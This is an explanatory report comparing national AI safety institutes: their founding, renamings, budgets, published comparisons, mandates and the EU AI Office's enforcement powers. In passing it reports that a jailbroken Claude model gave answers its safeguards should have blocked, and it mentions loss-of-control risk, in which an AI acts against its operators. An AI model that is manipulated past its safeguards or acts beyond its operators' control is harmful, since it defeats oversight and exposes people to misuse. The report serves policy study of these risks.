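# Comparing national AI safety institutes: budgets, mandates and outputs

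## What the national AI safety institutes are

An AI safety institute is a government-backed body that evaluates or studies the risks of advanced artificial intelligence. The UK and the US founded the first two in November 2023, and around ten governments now have or have announced one. Some are new organisations, some are older research centres with a new title, and one, the EU AI Office, is also a regulator. Several of these bodies no longer have "safety" in their names, and a few never did.

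*The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, defines the institutes more narrowly, as publicly funded research institutions that work to mitigate risks "from the frontier of AI development". It lists their jobs as research, testing and guidance. "Frontier" here means the most capable general-purpose models of the day. In the Bletchley Declaration, which governments issued at the UK's AI Safety Summit in November 2023, the term covers models that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced ones then in existence, so the boundary moves with each new generation. CSIS warns that others use "AI safety" more broadly, for weaker systems or for questions of bias and ethics, so two institutes can both work on AI safety and have little subject matter in common.

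### What a model evaluation is

A model evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The evaluators pick something that worries them, write tasks that would reveal it, run the model on them and score the results. The UK's AI Security Institute asks, for example, how much AI systems can assist with cyber attacks and how well existing safeguards prevent misuse.

The UK and US institutes examined both questions in a joint test in November 2024. According to *Are AI safety institutes shaping the future of trustworthy AI?*, an overview from the digital-policy site Digital Watch, they tested an updated version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from the American company Anthropic. They measured its abilities in biology, cyber operations and software work. They also tried jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into giving a response its developer meant to block,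 and the model gave answers that its safeguards should have prevented. A successful jailbreak means that a safeguard failed against that particular attack, but how much harm the answer could do depends on what the capability tests find.

CSIS compares the institutes to the US road-safety agency, which crash-tests new cars and rates them out of five stars, and suggests that institutes could grow into a similar arbiter for AI models. The comparison is only partly helpful because crash testers share a scale, while in 2024, according to CSIS, AI evaluators had not agreed on what counts as a frontier model or which steps a test should include. The institutes' international network has since published a list of key practices for measurement and a list of open questions, according to NIST (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US agency that hosts the American institute). An evaluation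 by one institute may therefore involve a very different amount and kind of work from an evaluation by another.

### How the group formed

UK Prime Minister Rishi Sunak announced the first national AI safety institute on 26 October 2023. The UK's Frontier AI Taskforce, set up that April, became the institute on 2 November, during the summit at Bletchley Park. The US announced its own institute at the same summit and placed it in NIST, part of the Commerce Department. Japan followed in February 2024.

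At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, a group of governments signed the Seoul Statement of Intent toward International Cooperation on AI Safety Science, and the US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, launched a network of institutes based on it. The signatories wanted to "accelerate the advancement of the science of AI safety". They left the means open, writing that cooperation "may include" coordinating research, sharing resources and information, developing best practices, and exchanging or jointly building evaluations. A few months later, CSIS was still urging the members to decide what the network was for and when it would deliver results.

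Singapore made its existing Digital Trust Centre its AI safety institute in the same month as the summit, and South Korea announced that it would create one. The Korean institute opened in November 2024, as did Canada's, which the Canadian government had promised in April. In France, two public research bodies announced a testing programme in May 2024, a forerunner of the national institute that the government created on 31 January 2025. India's electronics and IT minister had announced an Indian institute the day before. Australia's government announced one on 25 November 2025.

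Some members joined the network without having an institute. The ten initial members were the US, the UK, the EU, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, Canada, France, Kenya and Australia. When their experts first met, in San Francisco in November 2024, Kenya, Australia and France had not yet founded a body described as an AI safety institute. Germany and Italy signed the Seoul Statement, and some lists from the time of the summit count them as members, but the US confirmed in a September 2024 announcement that Kenya was the last of the initial ten. India has an institute but was not an initial member.

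The table covers the seven countries whose bodies people most often compare, then three others for contrast. Names and hosts are as of early December 2026.

| Jurisdiction | Official name | Host body | Founded |
|---|---|---|---|
| UK | AI Security Institute | Cabinet Office | 2 November 2023 |
| US | Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) | NIST, Department of Commerce | November 2023 |
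| Japan | Japan AI Safety Institute | Information-technology Promotion Agency | February 2024 |
| Singapore | Singapore AI Safety Institute | Nanyang Technological University | May 2024, from a centre founded in June 2022 |
| South Korea | Korea AI Safety Institute | Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute | November 2024 |
| Canada | Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute | Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada | November 2024 |
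| France | Institut national pour l'évaluation et la sécurité de l'intelligence artificielle (INESIA) | French government; the national metrology laboratory takes part | 31 January 2025 |
| EU | EU AI Office | European Commission, technology department (DG Connect) | January or May 2024 |
| India | IndiaAI Safety Institute | Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology, with universities and other partners | Announced 30 January 2025 |
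| Australia | Australian AI Safety Institute | Department of Industry, Science and Resources | Announced 25 November 2025 |

The last column mixes several kinds of date, and no single rule would make them fully comparable. Digital Watch dates the EU AI Office to January 2024, when the European Commission launched a package of AI measures that included it, while other accounts use May. For India and Australia, the only firm date is a minister's announcement. Sources can also differ on the host. Digital Watch puts Japan's institute under the Council for Science, Technology and Innovation, a government council, whereas the table lists the agency that houses it. These differences matter little unless someone divides a body's output by its age, when half a year either way makes a considerable difference for an institute that is barely two years old.

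### Why the names keep changing

The UK renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute on 14 February 2025, keeping the abbreviation AISI. Ministers told the UK Parliament that the institute concentrates on serious risks with security implications, such as help with chemical and biological weapons, cyber attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. Observers took the change as a sign that the institute would not work on algorithmic bias or freedom of speech.

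The US dropped the word "safety" a few months later, on 3 June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the US AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept Ditches Safety in AISI Rebrand* quotes his complaint that people had used "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security, and his assurance that the center would keep AI systems secure. The U.S. Department of Commerce kept the center within NIST. The international network also dropped the word in December 2025, when it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with the UK institute as its coordinator.

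The second American renaming has a different origin, almost certainly an executive order. President Trump signed the order on 29 September 2026, replacing the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" across the executive branch, as Yadav reported in *Trump officially renames Artificial Intelligence to 'Super Intelligence'*. The order obliges agencies to use the new term on their websites and in their reports and correspondence, according to Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'*. A post on X reported the center's new name on 5 October, and the broadcaster CNA was using it by 12 October, so the change most likely came in the first days of October.

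In the US center's new name, "super intelligence" means whatever US law already calls artificial intelligence, according to the order's definition as quoted by Business Today. The center has not switched to studying machines that surpass human intelligence. NIST's web page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, as it stood in late November 2026, describes the center's work with other agencies and on international standards in almost the same words as the Commerce Department's text of June 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". The 2025 renaming came with a new statement of purpose, while the 2026 renaming changed the vocabulary but not those duties.

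These name changes make it harder to follow one body over several years. The UK government's record for the old *AI Safety Institute* says it closed on 14 February 2025 because it changed its name, and lists the AI Security Institute as its successor. Someone who counts entries without reading the reason will find two British institutes, one of them closed. On NIST's news list, an announcement about incident response appears under the name CAISSI, while the center's April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, an openly downloadable model, appears under CAISI. A search for the current name will miss that evaluation. CAISI is also the abbreviation of the Canadian institute, which used it first. A budget or headcount attributed to "CAISI" could belong to either country, and the date does not always show which, because both bodies used the abbreviation from June 2025 until the autumn of 2026.

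### Where the UK and US institutes sit now

Sources differ on which part of government hosts the UK institute. The institute's directors, de Zoete and Burnikell, wrote to the prime minister at the end of November 2026. On 1 December, the footer of the web page for their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026) still described the institute as part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Elsewhere the host is listed as the Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet.

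In July 2026 Burnham's new government broke up the science department and shared out its functions. Responsibility for the UK institute moved to the Cabinet Office, according to the official fact sheet, *Machinery of Government changes*. The footer still names the science department, as the institute's description of itself correctly did in June, before the reorganisation.

The other label also comes from the government, which announced two days after the fact sheet, in *AI to power change at the heart of government*, that the institute would move to the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet. This new office covers the prime minister's office and the core functions of the Cabinet Office, so the two announcements describe much the same place at different levels. The government's organisation page for the *AI Security Institute* listed it as part of the Cabinet Office as of 18 November,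 and the Cabinet Office announced a senior appointment at the institute in September, in *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

The American center, by contrast, has a settled formal host but an unsettled chain of command. NIST still lists it as its own. But CNA, relaying a report by The Information, described a plan to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House, where they would report to the president's science and cyber advisers. In November an Associated Press story, carried in Spanish as Independent en Español's *Expertos de seguridad de IA de EEUU reportan a la Casa Blanca*, cited two unnamed former officials who said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. If that arrangement lasts, "Department of Commerce" in the table will show who employs the center's staff but little about who directs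 them.

### What a comparison has to settle

Which bodies count as national AI safety institutes depends on the definition. Using the network's 2024 membership includes Kenya but excludes India. Counting only bodies with "safety" in their names leaves out the two oldest institutes. Excluding regulators leaves out the EU AI Office, although its safety unit does much of what an institute does.

The institutes can be compared by budget, staff, access to models and published tests, but these measures may rank them differently. Akiko Murakami, who heads Japan's institute, acknowledged in 2024 that AI develops too quickly for traditional performance indicators and suggested looking for "alternative metrics", according to Digital Watch. Neither she nor the governments that fund these institutes can wait for agreement on what those metrics should be.

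What to compare depends largely on the purpose of the comparison. A finance ministry checking whether it underfunds its institute needs budgets calculated on a common basis. A minister deciding which foreign institute's test results to rely on needs to know which models each institute could examine, and how closely.

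## Published comparisons and what they measured

Five groups of researchers compared the institutes between June and October 2024, when the oldest institute was less than a year old. All five groups worked outside government and relied largely on public documents. Most institutes had published little or nothing by then, so the comparisons cover what governments had set up and promised, and include little about results.

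OMFIF, a think tank that follows central banks and public investors, published the earliest comparison, Julian Jacobs's *National approaches to AI safety diverge in focus*. Jacobs found that the American institute concentrated on domestic safety and the British one on international influence. Variengien and Martinet (2024) did not cover budgets in *AI Safety Institutes*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site that does not represent the OECD's official view. They drew attention to the EU AI Office's legal guarantee of access to models, which institutes elsewhere often lack.

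Three longer studies came out that autumn. In September, the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, published Alex Petropoulos's *The global AI safety institute network, explained*. In October, Araujo, Fort and Guest (2024) tried to define what the new institutes had in common in *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, and CSIS published its paper on the international network.

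| Study (2024) | Bodies | What it compares | Evidence | Kind of finding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OMFIF, June | UK, US, Japan, Canada | Founding date, funding, head, policy focus | Own analysis, method not given | Describes, then calls for binding rules |
| Variengien and Martinet, July | UK, US, Japan, Canada, Singapore, EU | Functions and legal mandates | Method not given | Describes |
| Centre for Future Generations, September | UK, US, EU, Japan, Singapore, France | Leadership dates, roles, activities, parent department, funding | Desk research and interviews | Judges |
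| Araujo and colleagues, October | The same six and Canada | Activities, funding, institutional model | Official documents; most funding figures from the Centre for Future Generations | Classifies |
| CSIS, October | The network's ten initial members | Annual budget, staff, nine functions | Public statements and private conversations with officials | Describes, then recommends |

None of the five includes the number of models an institute had tested or how closely it could examine them.

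### A "first wave" of three

Araujo and colleagues wanted to identify the typical features of an AI safety institute. They found seven jurisdictions with something like one, but limited their description to the UK, the US and Japan, which they called the first wave. All three had drawn heavily on the British process that led to the Bletchley summit.

According to the paper, first-wave institutes are government bodies with a technical focus and a mandate for the safety of advanced AI. They do not have regulatory powers, a complex bureaucracy or responsibility for everything their government does about AI. The paper argues that most of these traits are useful. A government body can negotiate for access to models more easily, because a company that refuses may fear stronger enforcement later. A body without regulatory powers can move faster, because it avoids much of the procedure and political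 conflict that come with them.

The paper sorts the institutes' work into research, standards and cooperation, with safety evaluations central to all three. Research produces tests, which can become the basis of a standard, and institutes that use the same tests can exchange results. The paper distinguishes developing a standard, which means working out good practice and writing it up as a guideline, from setting one, which means turning the guideline into a rule that others must or should follow. The UK institute only developed standards and left setting them to the AI Standards Hub, which the Alan Turing Institute leads. The US institute explicitly planned to influence official standards. The EU AI Office was the only body whose standards work fed directly into regulation.

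The paper leaves the EU office out of the first wave largely because it is a regulator as well as an evaluator. It leaves out Canada and Singapore for a weaker reason, a lack of information. Canada had announced an institute but published no updates, and Singapore had given an existing centre a new job without making clear how much had changed. The paper suggests that France's evaluation centre, which put more weight on innovation, might start a second wave with more appeal to developing countries.

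Japan fits awkwardly in the group because, according to the paper, its institute had explicitly ruled out research and development, even though research is one of the three core functions. The paper adds that the institute would probably draw on evaluations by others. Only the UK had published significant work on concrete evaluations, while the American institute had detailed plans and a draft guideline on misuse. The "first wave" is therefore mostly a description of the British institute, together with two others that resembled it in form and intention. The paper calls its account a "simplified snapshot", and it worked well as one. The three institutes work less well as a comparator group, meaning a set of bodies alike enough to measure against each other, because they differed most in research, the activity that was supposed to unite them.

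The paper also discusses the common criticisms that the institutes specialise too narrowly, duplicate existing bodies and depend on the companies they test. To address duplication, it mainly proposes a division of labour. Japan might work on the governance of computing hardware, for example, and the UK and Canada on research. If governments took that advice, it would become harder each year to compare the institutes by a single measure.

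### Similar budgets or unequal ones

CSIS found "strong similarities in funding and staff size". Annual budgets were around $10 million, except in the UK, where the budget was about £50 million ($65 million), and the established institutes had 20 to 30 staff each. A few weeks earlier, the Centre for Future Generations had looked at much the same bodies and listed "funding disparities" among its key findings.

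Both descriptions are defensible, and they differ mainly because they use different British figures. CSIS compared single-year budgets, which makes the UK's about six and a half times the typical one. The Centre compared the UK's initial £100 million with the $10 million that the US institute received for 2024/25, a ratio of almost 13 to 1 at OMFIF's exchange rate of the time. None of the studies adjusted for purchasing power. CSIS was also arguing that the network had a sound basis for cooperation, and similar budgets supported that argument. Petropoulos wanted to know which institutes would have the most influence, so he was interested in the differences.

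CSIS applied the same approach to the institutes' work. From public statements it drew up nine functions:

- research on safety tools
- developing evaluation tools
- testing AI systems
- publishing standards and guidelines
- informing the public
- forming consortia
- promoting guidelines abroad
- investigating breaches of domestic regulation
- encouraging innovation

Most members planned to concentrate on the first seven, and only the EU had a regulatory role. This is evidence of what members intended to do, as Kenya and Australia did not yet have an institute and CSIS could point to finished work from only some of the others. The CSIS paper, which Microsoft funded, did not rank the members, but it named the American, British and Singaporean institutes as more mature and recommended that members' influence in the network depend on their contributions.

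Petropoulos made the strongest judgments. He measured how quickly each body got going after it announced its senior leadership. The UK published a progress report after 81 days, and the US hired a prominent researcher, Paul Christiano, as head of AI safety after 74 days. The EU AI Office still had no head for its safety unit after more than 104 days. He concluded that the office "is not an AI Safety Institute" and that a new institution might do that job better.

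The measured delays depend heavily on the starting date. Christiano's appointment took about 166 days, counting from the announcement of the US institute in November 2023. The EU office still comes last on that basis, and Petropoulos calculates that its lag grows, but this comparison covers only how fast each body announced senior staff. Singapore complicates the broader claim that institutes built from scratch move faster, because it had converted an existing centre and had already tested a frontier model for weaknesses. Petropoulos thought it was too early for firm conclusions about which design works.

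The two studies contradict each other on Japan. The Centre's table gives Japan's institute a single role, research and development, but Araujo and colleagues say the institute had ruled that out. The disagreement is odd because the studies are closely related. A note in the Centre's mapping credits its list of roles to a forthcoming publication from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), almost certainly the paper by Araujo and colleagues, which appeared a month later. Araujo and colleagues took nearly all their funding figures from the Centre, and they thank Petropoulos for comments. *Which Information should the UK and US AISI share* (2025) lists both studies in its references, and a reader could easily mistake them for independent confirmation of the same facts.

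### How a budget figure travels

The UK's £100 million figure changed meaning between two comparisons. The Centre for Future Generations' table lists £100 million, "funding secured until 2030". Further down, Petropoulos explains that the institute had received over £100 million in initial investment, and that the government had separately promised to keep its yearly funding at the 2024/25 level until 2030. Araujo and colleagues credit the Centre but give the funding as "£100 million until 2030", which, without the comma, reads as one multi-year total.

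The £100 million was also announced before the institute existed. Another footnote in Araujo and colleagues' paper cites a UK government announcement from April 2023, whose title begins "Initial £100 Million for Expert Taskforce" and gives no end date for the money. According to the title, the taskforce, which later became the institute, was meant to help the UK build and adopt safe AI.

Taken literally, "£100 million until 2030" means about £14 million a year over seven financial years. That is less than a third of the £50 million a year that CSIS heard from its sources, and it would mean the British institute cost less than twice as much as the American one. In August 2026 the personal website veda.ng (2026) still listed a £100 million "envelope through 2030" beside CSIS's £50 million a year, although two years at that rate would have used up the £100 million.

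Published comparisons left out different details of Canada's C$50 million in funding. Araujo and colleagues took the figure from an April 2024 speech by the deputy prime minister. OMFIF gives the correct currency in its table but writes only "$50m" in its text, which overstates the sum by almost 40% if the reader assumes US dollars. CSIS correctly converted the figure to about US$36 million but described the period as unspecified, although the Centre had already reported that it was the five years of the 2024–2029 federal budget. Over that period, Canada's institute had about US$7 million a year, somewhat below the level that CSIS thought typical.

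Claims in words also changed as later publications repeated them. Araujo and colleagues called the institutes "one of the first", and "perhaps the first", models of AI governance that several governments had adopted in similar form. Iyer (2024), in *From Safety to Innovation*, a summary of their paper, shortened this to "first institutional models". All Tech Is Human's *The Global Landscape of AI Safety Institutes*, a later overview that cites the paper, calls them the first model on a global scale, without any hedge. Iyer also wrote, incorrectly, that the paper had focused on jurisdictions that use the name "AI Safety Institute". The paper discusses at some length why bodies with other names should be included, and it leaves Canada out of the first wave even though Canada used the name.

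A careful reader can catch most of these errors by checking the cited source, but some are in the original. Petropoulos writes that the UK institute hired 50 years' worth of experience from frontier laboratories, and a few paragraphs later that it had tripled this to 150 hours.

### What has expired since 2024

The institutes have changed so much that the 2024 studies are now useful mainly as history. Araujo and colleagues lacked the information to classify Canada's institute, which has since opened, as have France's and South Korea's.

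The trait that Araujo and colleagues put first, a focus on safety, has changed the most, as the UK and US renamings suggest. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two shifts in the UK institute's mandate within 15 months.

The UK institute had 130 dedicated staff at the end of 2024, according to *英 정부, AI 보안연구소에 '1천200억원' 쏟았다…한국은?* (ZDNet Korea, 2025), which compares it with the Korean institute. Two months earlier, CSIS had put established institutes at 20 to 30 people. The UK institute can hardly have grown more than fourfold in that time, so the two counts probably define staff differently.

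The British budget figures in all five studies are out of date. The government allocated £66 million for 2025/26 and announced another £120 million in October 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*. The American figure has barely changed. CSIS noted a request to Congress for an extra $47.7 million, partly for the institute, which would have raised the network's average budget considerably. In 2026 the US center was still due to receive about $10 million, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report republished in The Indian Express.

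Petropoulos's main forecast has held up well. He expected the UK institute to keep leading the network because of its early start, money and staff, and it now coordinates the network. CSIS had urged the US to seek that position and commit the resources needed to earn it.

### Comparisons since 2025

No later study has repeated the 2024 exercise across the same institutes with better data. The ZDNet Korea article is more careful than most of the think-tank work in that it uses official budget documents for a single year. It puts the Korean institute's 2025 operating budget at 7.21 billion won, against the equivalent of 123.6 billion won for the British one. It also reports a Korean total of about 18.8 billion won that includes a separate research programme on AI safety. The British budget is therefore 17 times the Korean one, or six and a half times if the research programme counts.

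Other comparisons argue for a position. A post on the personal blog hey.paris compares Australia's planned institute, which has $29.9 million in funding, with the British and American ones, and warns that Australia must decide whether it wants a research organisation or "a policy shop". The post also says that the US institute "collapsed" when the government changed. That is an overstatement, because the institute survived under a new name with a different purpose, but the warning about depending on one administration's goodwill is reasonable.

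Academic work has mostly shifted to comparing units other than national institutes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* assesses the UK institute as one case among several forms of AI governance. It rates the institute "adequate" on subsidiarity, roughly whether capacity sits at the right level, partly because other countries can use the British testing software. It also describes the network's coordinating role as "increasingly nominal", since the US had withdrawn from joint testing. That may be too harsh, as the network published agreed practices for automated evaluations in February 2026. *Automated Analysis of Global AI Safety Initiatives* (2026) uses a language model to sort safety initiatives by a taxonomy. This could make updates easier, but it does not show what any institute costs or achieves.

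Comparisons of countries treat an institute as one item on a list. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) includes AI governance institutes in a checklist of measures that countries could adopt. *State of AI Governance 2025* (2026), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, compares the measures of governments, companies and international gatherings. It also wrongly states that the US and the EU refused to sign the declaration at the Paris summit of February 2025. The countries that declined were the US and the UK.

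The World Internet Conference, a China-based organisation, published the most elaborate of these country comparisons, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, in November 2026 as part of a planned annual series. Researchers at Renmin University and the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance led the writing. Using public information up to the end of August 2026, they placed each of 24 countries in one of five tiers, from S down to D, on each of 22 indicators. They stress that the results do not rank countries' capacity, but they count the top two tiers, S and A, as "relatively stable arrangements". These tiers made up 51% of assessments in institutions and organisation, the highest share of any area, and 34% in technical safety and evaluation.

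Each tier depends on a set of yes-or-no questions, several of which concern institutes. These include whether a national AI safety institute or equivalent exists, and whether the government has published a dedicated budget for AI governance, of any size, which can include money for the institute. A country reaches the top tier on safety research if it has a national research institution or programme, dedicated funding, a published method for assessing risk and at least one official research report since 2024, with no extra credit for further reports.

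On the indicator for coordination and regulation, a country that has an institute but neither a coordinating body nor an authority with legal powers over AI cannot score above tier C, the second lowest. This is a reasonable measure of a country's preparedness, since an institute without regulatory powers cannot enforce anything. But it barely measures the institute's quality, and a government could not use it to decide whether its own institute is underfunded.

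No government or international organisation appears to publish a regularly updated comparison of the institutes themselves. Two searches of the preprint site arXiv, one of news and one of the general web had found none by early December 2026. Those searches did not check the individual websites of parliaments, audit offices, the OECD or the international network, so an official comparison may exist there. The World Internet Conference's series may become a regular comparison of institutes, but it currently compares countries.

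## What each institute is charged to do

Two of the 2024 studies disagreed on whether Japan's institute does research, partly because both relied on short summaries of each institute's purpose. More of these questions can be settled from an institute's mandate, which is the work its government has assigned it and the powers that come with that work. Mandates differ in their legal basis, the risks and tasks they cover, and the power they give institutes over AI companies.

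### Legal basis

Only two of the ten bodies appear to have their role set out in law. The European Commission created the EU AI Office by decision in January 2024, and the EU's AI Act then gave the office duties that only new legislation can remove. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to run an AI safety institute and lists its tasks. The other eight bodies exist by decision of a government or minister.

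The UK institute's founding text is a command paper, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, published by DSIT (2023), the science department that ran the institute at the time. Ministers use command papers to inform Parliament of their policy, and Parliament does not have to vote on them. In *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update*, the then science secretary, Donelan (2023), told a House of Lords committee that the paper would outline the institute's functions and scope. No statute fixed these, so her successor, Peter Kyle, could change the institute's name and emphasis 15 months later with a written statement.

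The American center has no statute of its own either, although a bill in the House of Representatives would give it one. Its current task list comes from a June 2025 Commerce Department press release, *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*.

Other countries' institutes began with an existing body, a budget commitment or a minister's announcement. France created INESIA without making it a separate legal entity.

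The blog hey.paris argues that Australia should establish its institute in law to protect its mission from a change of government. A statute would slow a change of mission, but how much protection it gives depends on its wording. Korean law permits the minister to run an institute, which is much weaker than requiring one. The EU AI Office has the strongest legal basis of the ten, but it is a department of the Commission and is not independent of the commissioners.

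### Risks in scope

Most mandates that name particular risks include cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons. By May 2024 the UK institute was testing whether models could help with these, according to Araujo and colleagues. It also tested whether models could act on their own in ways that people would struggle to control, and whether users could get around the models' safeguards. The American center must concentrate on "demonstrable risks", and NIST gives cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons as examples.

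The mandates differ more sharply on loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models treats it as a systemic risk, next to cyber attacks, weapons of mass destruction and harmful manipulation. Job advertisements for Australia's institute, quoted by hey.paris, mentioned loss-of-control scenarios, information integrity and misuse of chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear knowledge. The American list does not mention it. The center could still study it, since the three named risks are only examples, but the word "demonstrable" favours dangers that a tester can already show in a model.

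Only the American center is explicitly charged with examining the models of rival countries, a task that concerns economic and intelligence policy as much as safety. It must look for backdoors (hidden ways into a system) and signs of foreign influence. It must also assess how widely foreign systems are used and the state of international competition.

Singapore's institute works on content assurance, which the Centre for Future Generations describes as transparency about where and how AI-generated content originated. India's programme gives more attention to bias, privacy and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video), which matter a great deal in a country that mostly uses models built elsewhere. The UK government, however, has told its institute not to focus on bias. An Indian tool for detecting bias and a British test of hacking ability therefore have no common scale, even if a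 comparison counts each as one output.

### Main tasks

The UK institute mainly tests AI systems. *How the AI Safety Institute is approaching evaluations*, an article by Buckley (2024) for the trade association techUK, lists its three core functions as evaluating advanced systems, doing foundational safety research and exchanging information. The best evidence that testing comes first is how the government divided the work of the taskforce that preceded the institute. The institute took over the taskforce's safety research and evaluations. According to Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, the ministry kept the search for new uses of AI in the public sector and the effort to strengthen the UK's own AI capabilities. The institute therefore started with no duty to promote AI.

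The American center's work is also mostly testing. Three of the six tasks on NIST's list are evaluations, and a fourth is to develop evaluation methods with other agencies. The remaining two are to write guidelines and voluntary standards, and to represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology. None of the other nine bodies appears to have a task like the last one.

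"Frontier testing" describes the American center's work less well than the British institute's, because part of the center's visible work concerns models that are already public. It evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro and the Chinese company Z.ai's GLM-5.2, both of which anyone can download. NIST also reports an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for federal agencies, to support evaluations when the government procures AI. Agencies use procurement tests to judge whether a product suits their purposes, so these tests have a different audience from pre-release tests of dangerous capabilities.

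Japan's institute mainly writes guidance. In a passage that Araujo and colleagues quote, it described its role as surveying AI safety, examining evaluation methods and creating standards in support of the government. Japan's guides to evaluating AI systems and to red teaming (deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses) fit this description. The institute also brings together ministries and public research organisations, which helps explain why outside accounts disagree about which part of government it belongs to. The Centre for Future Generations described it as having a research role, but the institute's own description does not support this.

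Singapore's institute develops testing methods, and promoting the use of AI is not on its task list. That promotion, often attributed to the institute, falls mostly to the organisations around it. The Centre for Future Generations lists its parent as the Infocomm Media Development Authority, whose job is to develop the country's digital industry. The Centre warned that Singapore's body would have to balance safety against innovation and adoption, but its table lists only research subjects for the institute: testing and evaluation, the safe design and deployment of models, and content assurance. The institute itself adds governance and policy. As a university centre, it may well feel some pressure from a funder that wants AI adopted.

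Canada's institute mainly supports research. Before it opened, Araujo and colleagues had listed its activity as evaluations, but they had little information beyond an agreement between the UK and Canada. The government then divided the research between CIFAR (the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research), which funds work by academics, and the National Research Council, a federal agency that carries out projects on the government's priorities.

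South Korea's institute is harder to classify. The AI Basic Act lists its tasks without ranking them: analysing risks, researching policy, researching evaluation criteria and methods, working on safety technology and standards, and cooperating internationally. Most of this is research, and the institute sits inside a large state research organisation. The 2025 budget also gave more to the separate AI safety research programme than to the institute's operations. "Research" is therefore a reasonable label for its main task, but the law would equally allow it to focus on testing.

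India's AI safety institute belongs to the "safe and trusted AI" part of the IndiaAI Mission, the government's programme to build up the country's AI industry. It works as a hub, with universities and other partners doing much of the research. Its projects include tools for reducing bias and auditing algorithms.

France's INESIA is a network of existing state technical bodies, only some of which are laboratories. Its members are the national computer science institute Inria, the metrology laboratory LNE, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, and PEReN, a government office that lends data expertise to regulators. Its mandate is to analyse systemic risks to national security, support the regulation of AI and evaluate how well models perform. The government's defence and security secretariat and the economy ministry's directorate for enterprise steer it together, and the security services have a say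 in what the laboratories investigate.

When the sources on Australia's institute appeared, it had announced more than it had done. The minister promised an ability to assess the risks of AI continually, and the blog hey.paris quotes a plan for expert capability to "monitor, test and share information". On paper, testing is therefore the institute's main task. The blog asks whether this means testing models before Australians can use them, joining international evaluations or studying risks particular to Australia. The last two are more likely because Australia lacks frontier developers, so this classification is provisional.

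### The EU AI Office's powers

The EU AI Office's main task is to enforce the AI Act, which has placed duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2025. These companies must document their models, publish a summary of their training data and have a policy for complying with copyright law. Providers of models with systemic risk, meaning risks large enough to affect the EU as a whole, must also test those models, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (basic computer calculations).

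For the first year the office could help companies comply but had no power to punish them. The Commission's enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and they follow a sequence:

1. The Commission can request a provider's documentation and any other information it needs to check whether the provider complies. The office may first open what the Act calls a structured dialogue.
2. The office can evaluate the model itself if the information proves insufficient, or if it wants to investigate systemic risks, especially after an alert from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must first consult the European AI Board, which represents the member states. The Commission can appoint outside experts and request access through a programming interface or other technical means, including source code.
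3. The Commission can ask the provider to comply with its duties, to reduce a serious risk that an evaluation has found, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model.
4. The Commission can fine a provider that breaks the rules intentionally or through negligence. The maximum is 3% of the company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

For a company with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is 3% of turnover, or €600 million on a turnover of €20 billion. A provider also risks a fine for giving misleading information, refusing access for an evaluation or ignoring a requested measure. A company that turns down the UK institute may lose goodwill, but it breaks no comparable law.

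The AI Act does not require the Commission's approval before a company releases a general-purpose model, so the office intervenes with companies that are already on the market or about to enter it. Providers of models released before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. Most of the formal powers belong to the Commission, which entrusts the work to the office. The Commission as a whole decides on large fines, so the office's technical staff can find a violation that goes unpenalized.

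### Why the other institutes lack such powers

In its 2024 study, the Centre for Future Generations called the EU office the only institute with regulatory powers, and this still appears true in late 2026. An institute needs legislation to demand information or impose fines, and the other governments have either passed no such law or given these powers to another body.

In South Korea, the AI Basic Act lets the science ministry investigate companies and impose administrative fines of up to 30 million won (roughly US$20,000), while the institute provides expertise. Japan's 2025 AI law has no penalties. France cannot give INESIA the powers of the EU AI Office, because the EU's AI Act reserves the supervision of general-purpose models to the Commission.

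Before Canada's AI safety institute opened, *What might the Canadian AI Safety Institute look like?*, an article from the University of Toronto's Schwartz Reisman Institute, discussed giving it the power to approve models before release or to compel companies to provide access. The article said Canada might follow the EU because its proposed AI law resembled the European one, but that bill died when Parliament was prorogued in January 2025.

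In the US, President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, set up a voluntary framework through which developers can give the government early access to powerful models. Under its terms, the order does not authorise mandatory licensing or approval. The same day, OpenAI called for mandatory pre-release testing by the American center, according to The Decoder's *Trump's new executive order wants AI companies to voluntarily submit models*. The Decoder thought that genuine concern and business interest both played a part, because large companies could bear a compulsory review more easily.

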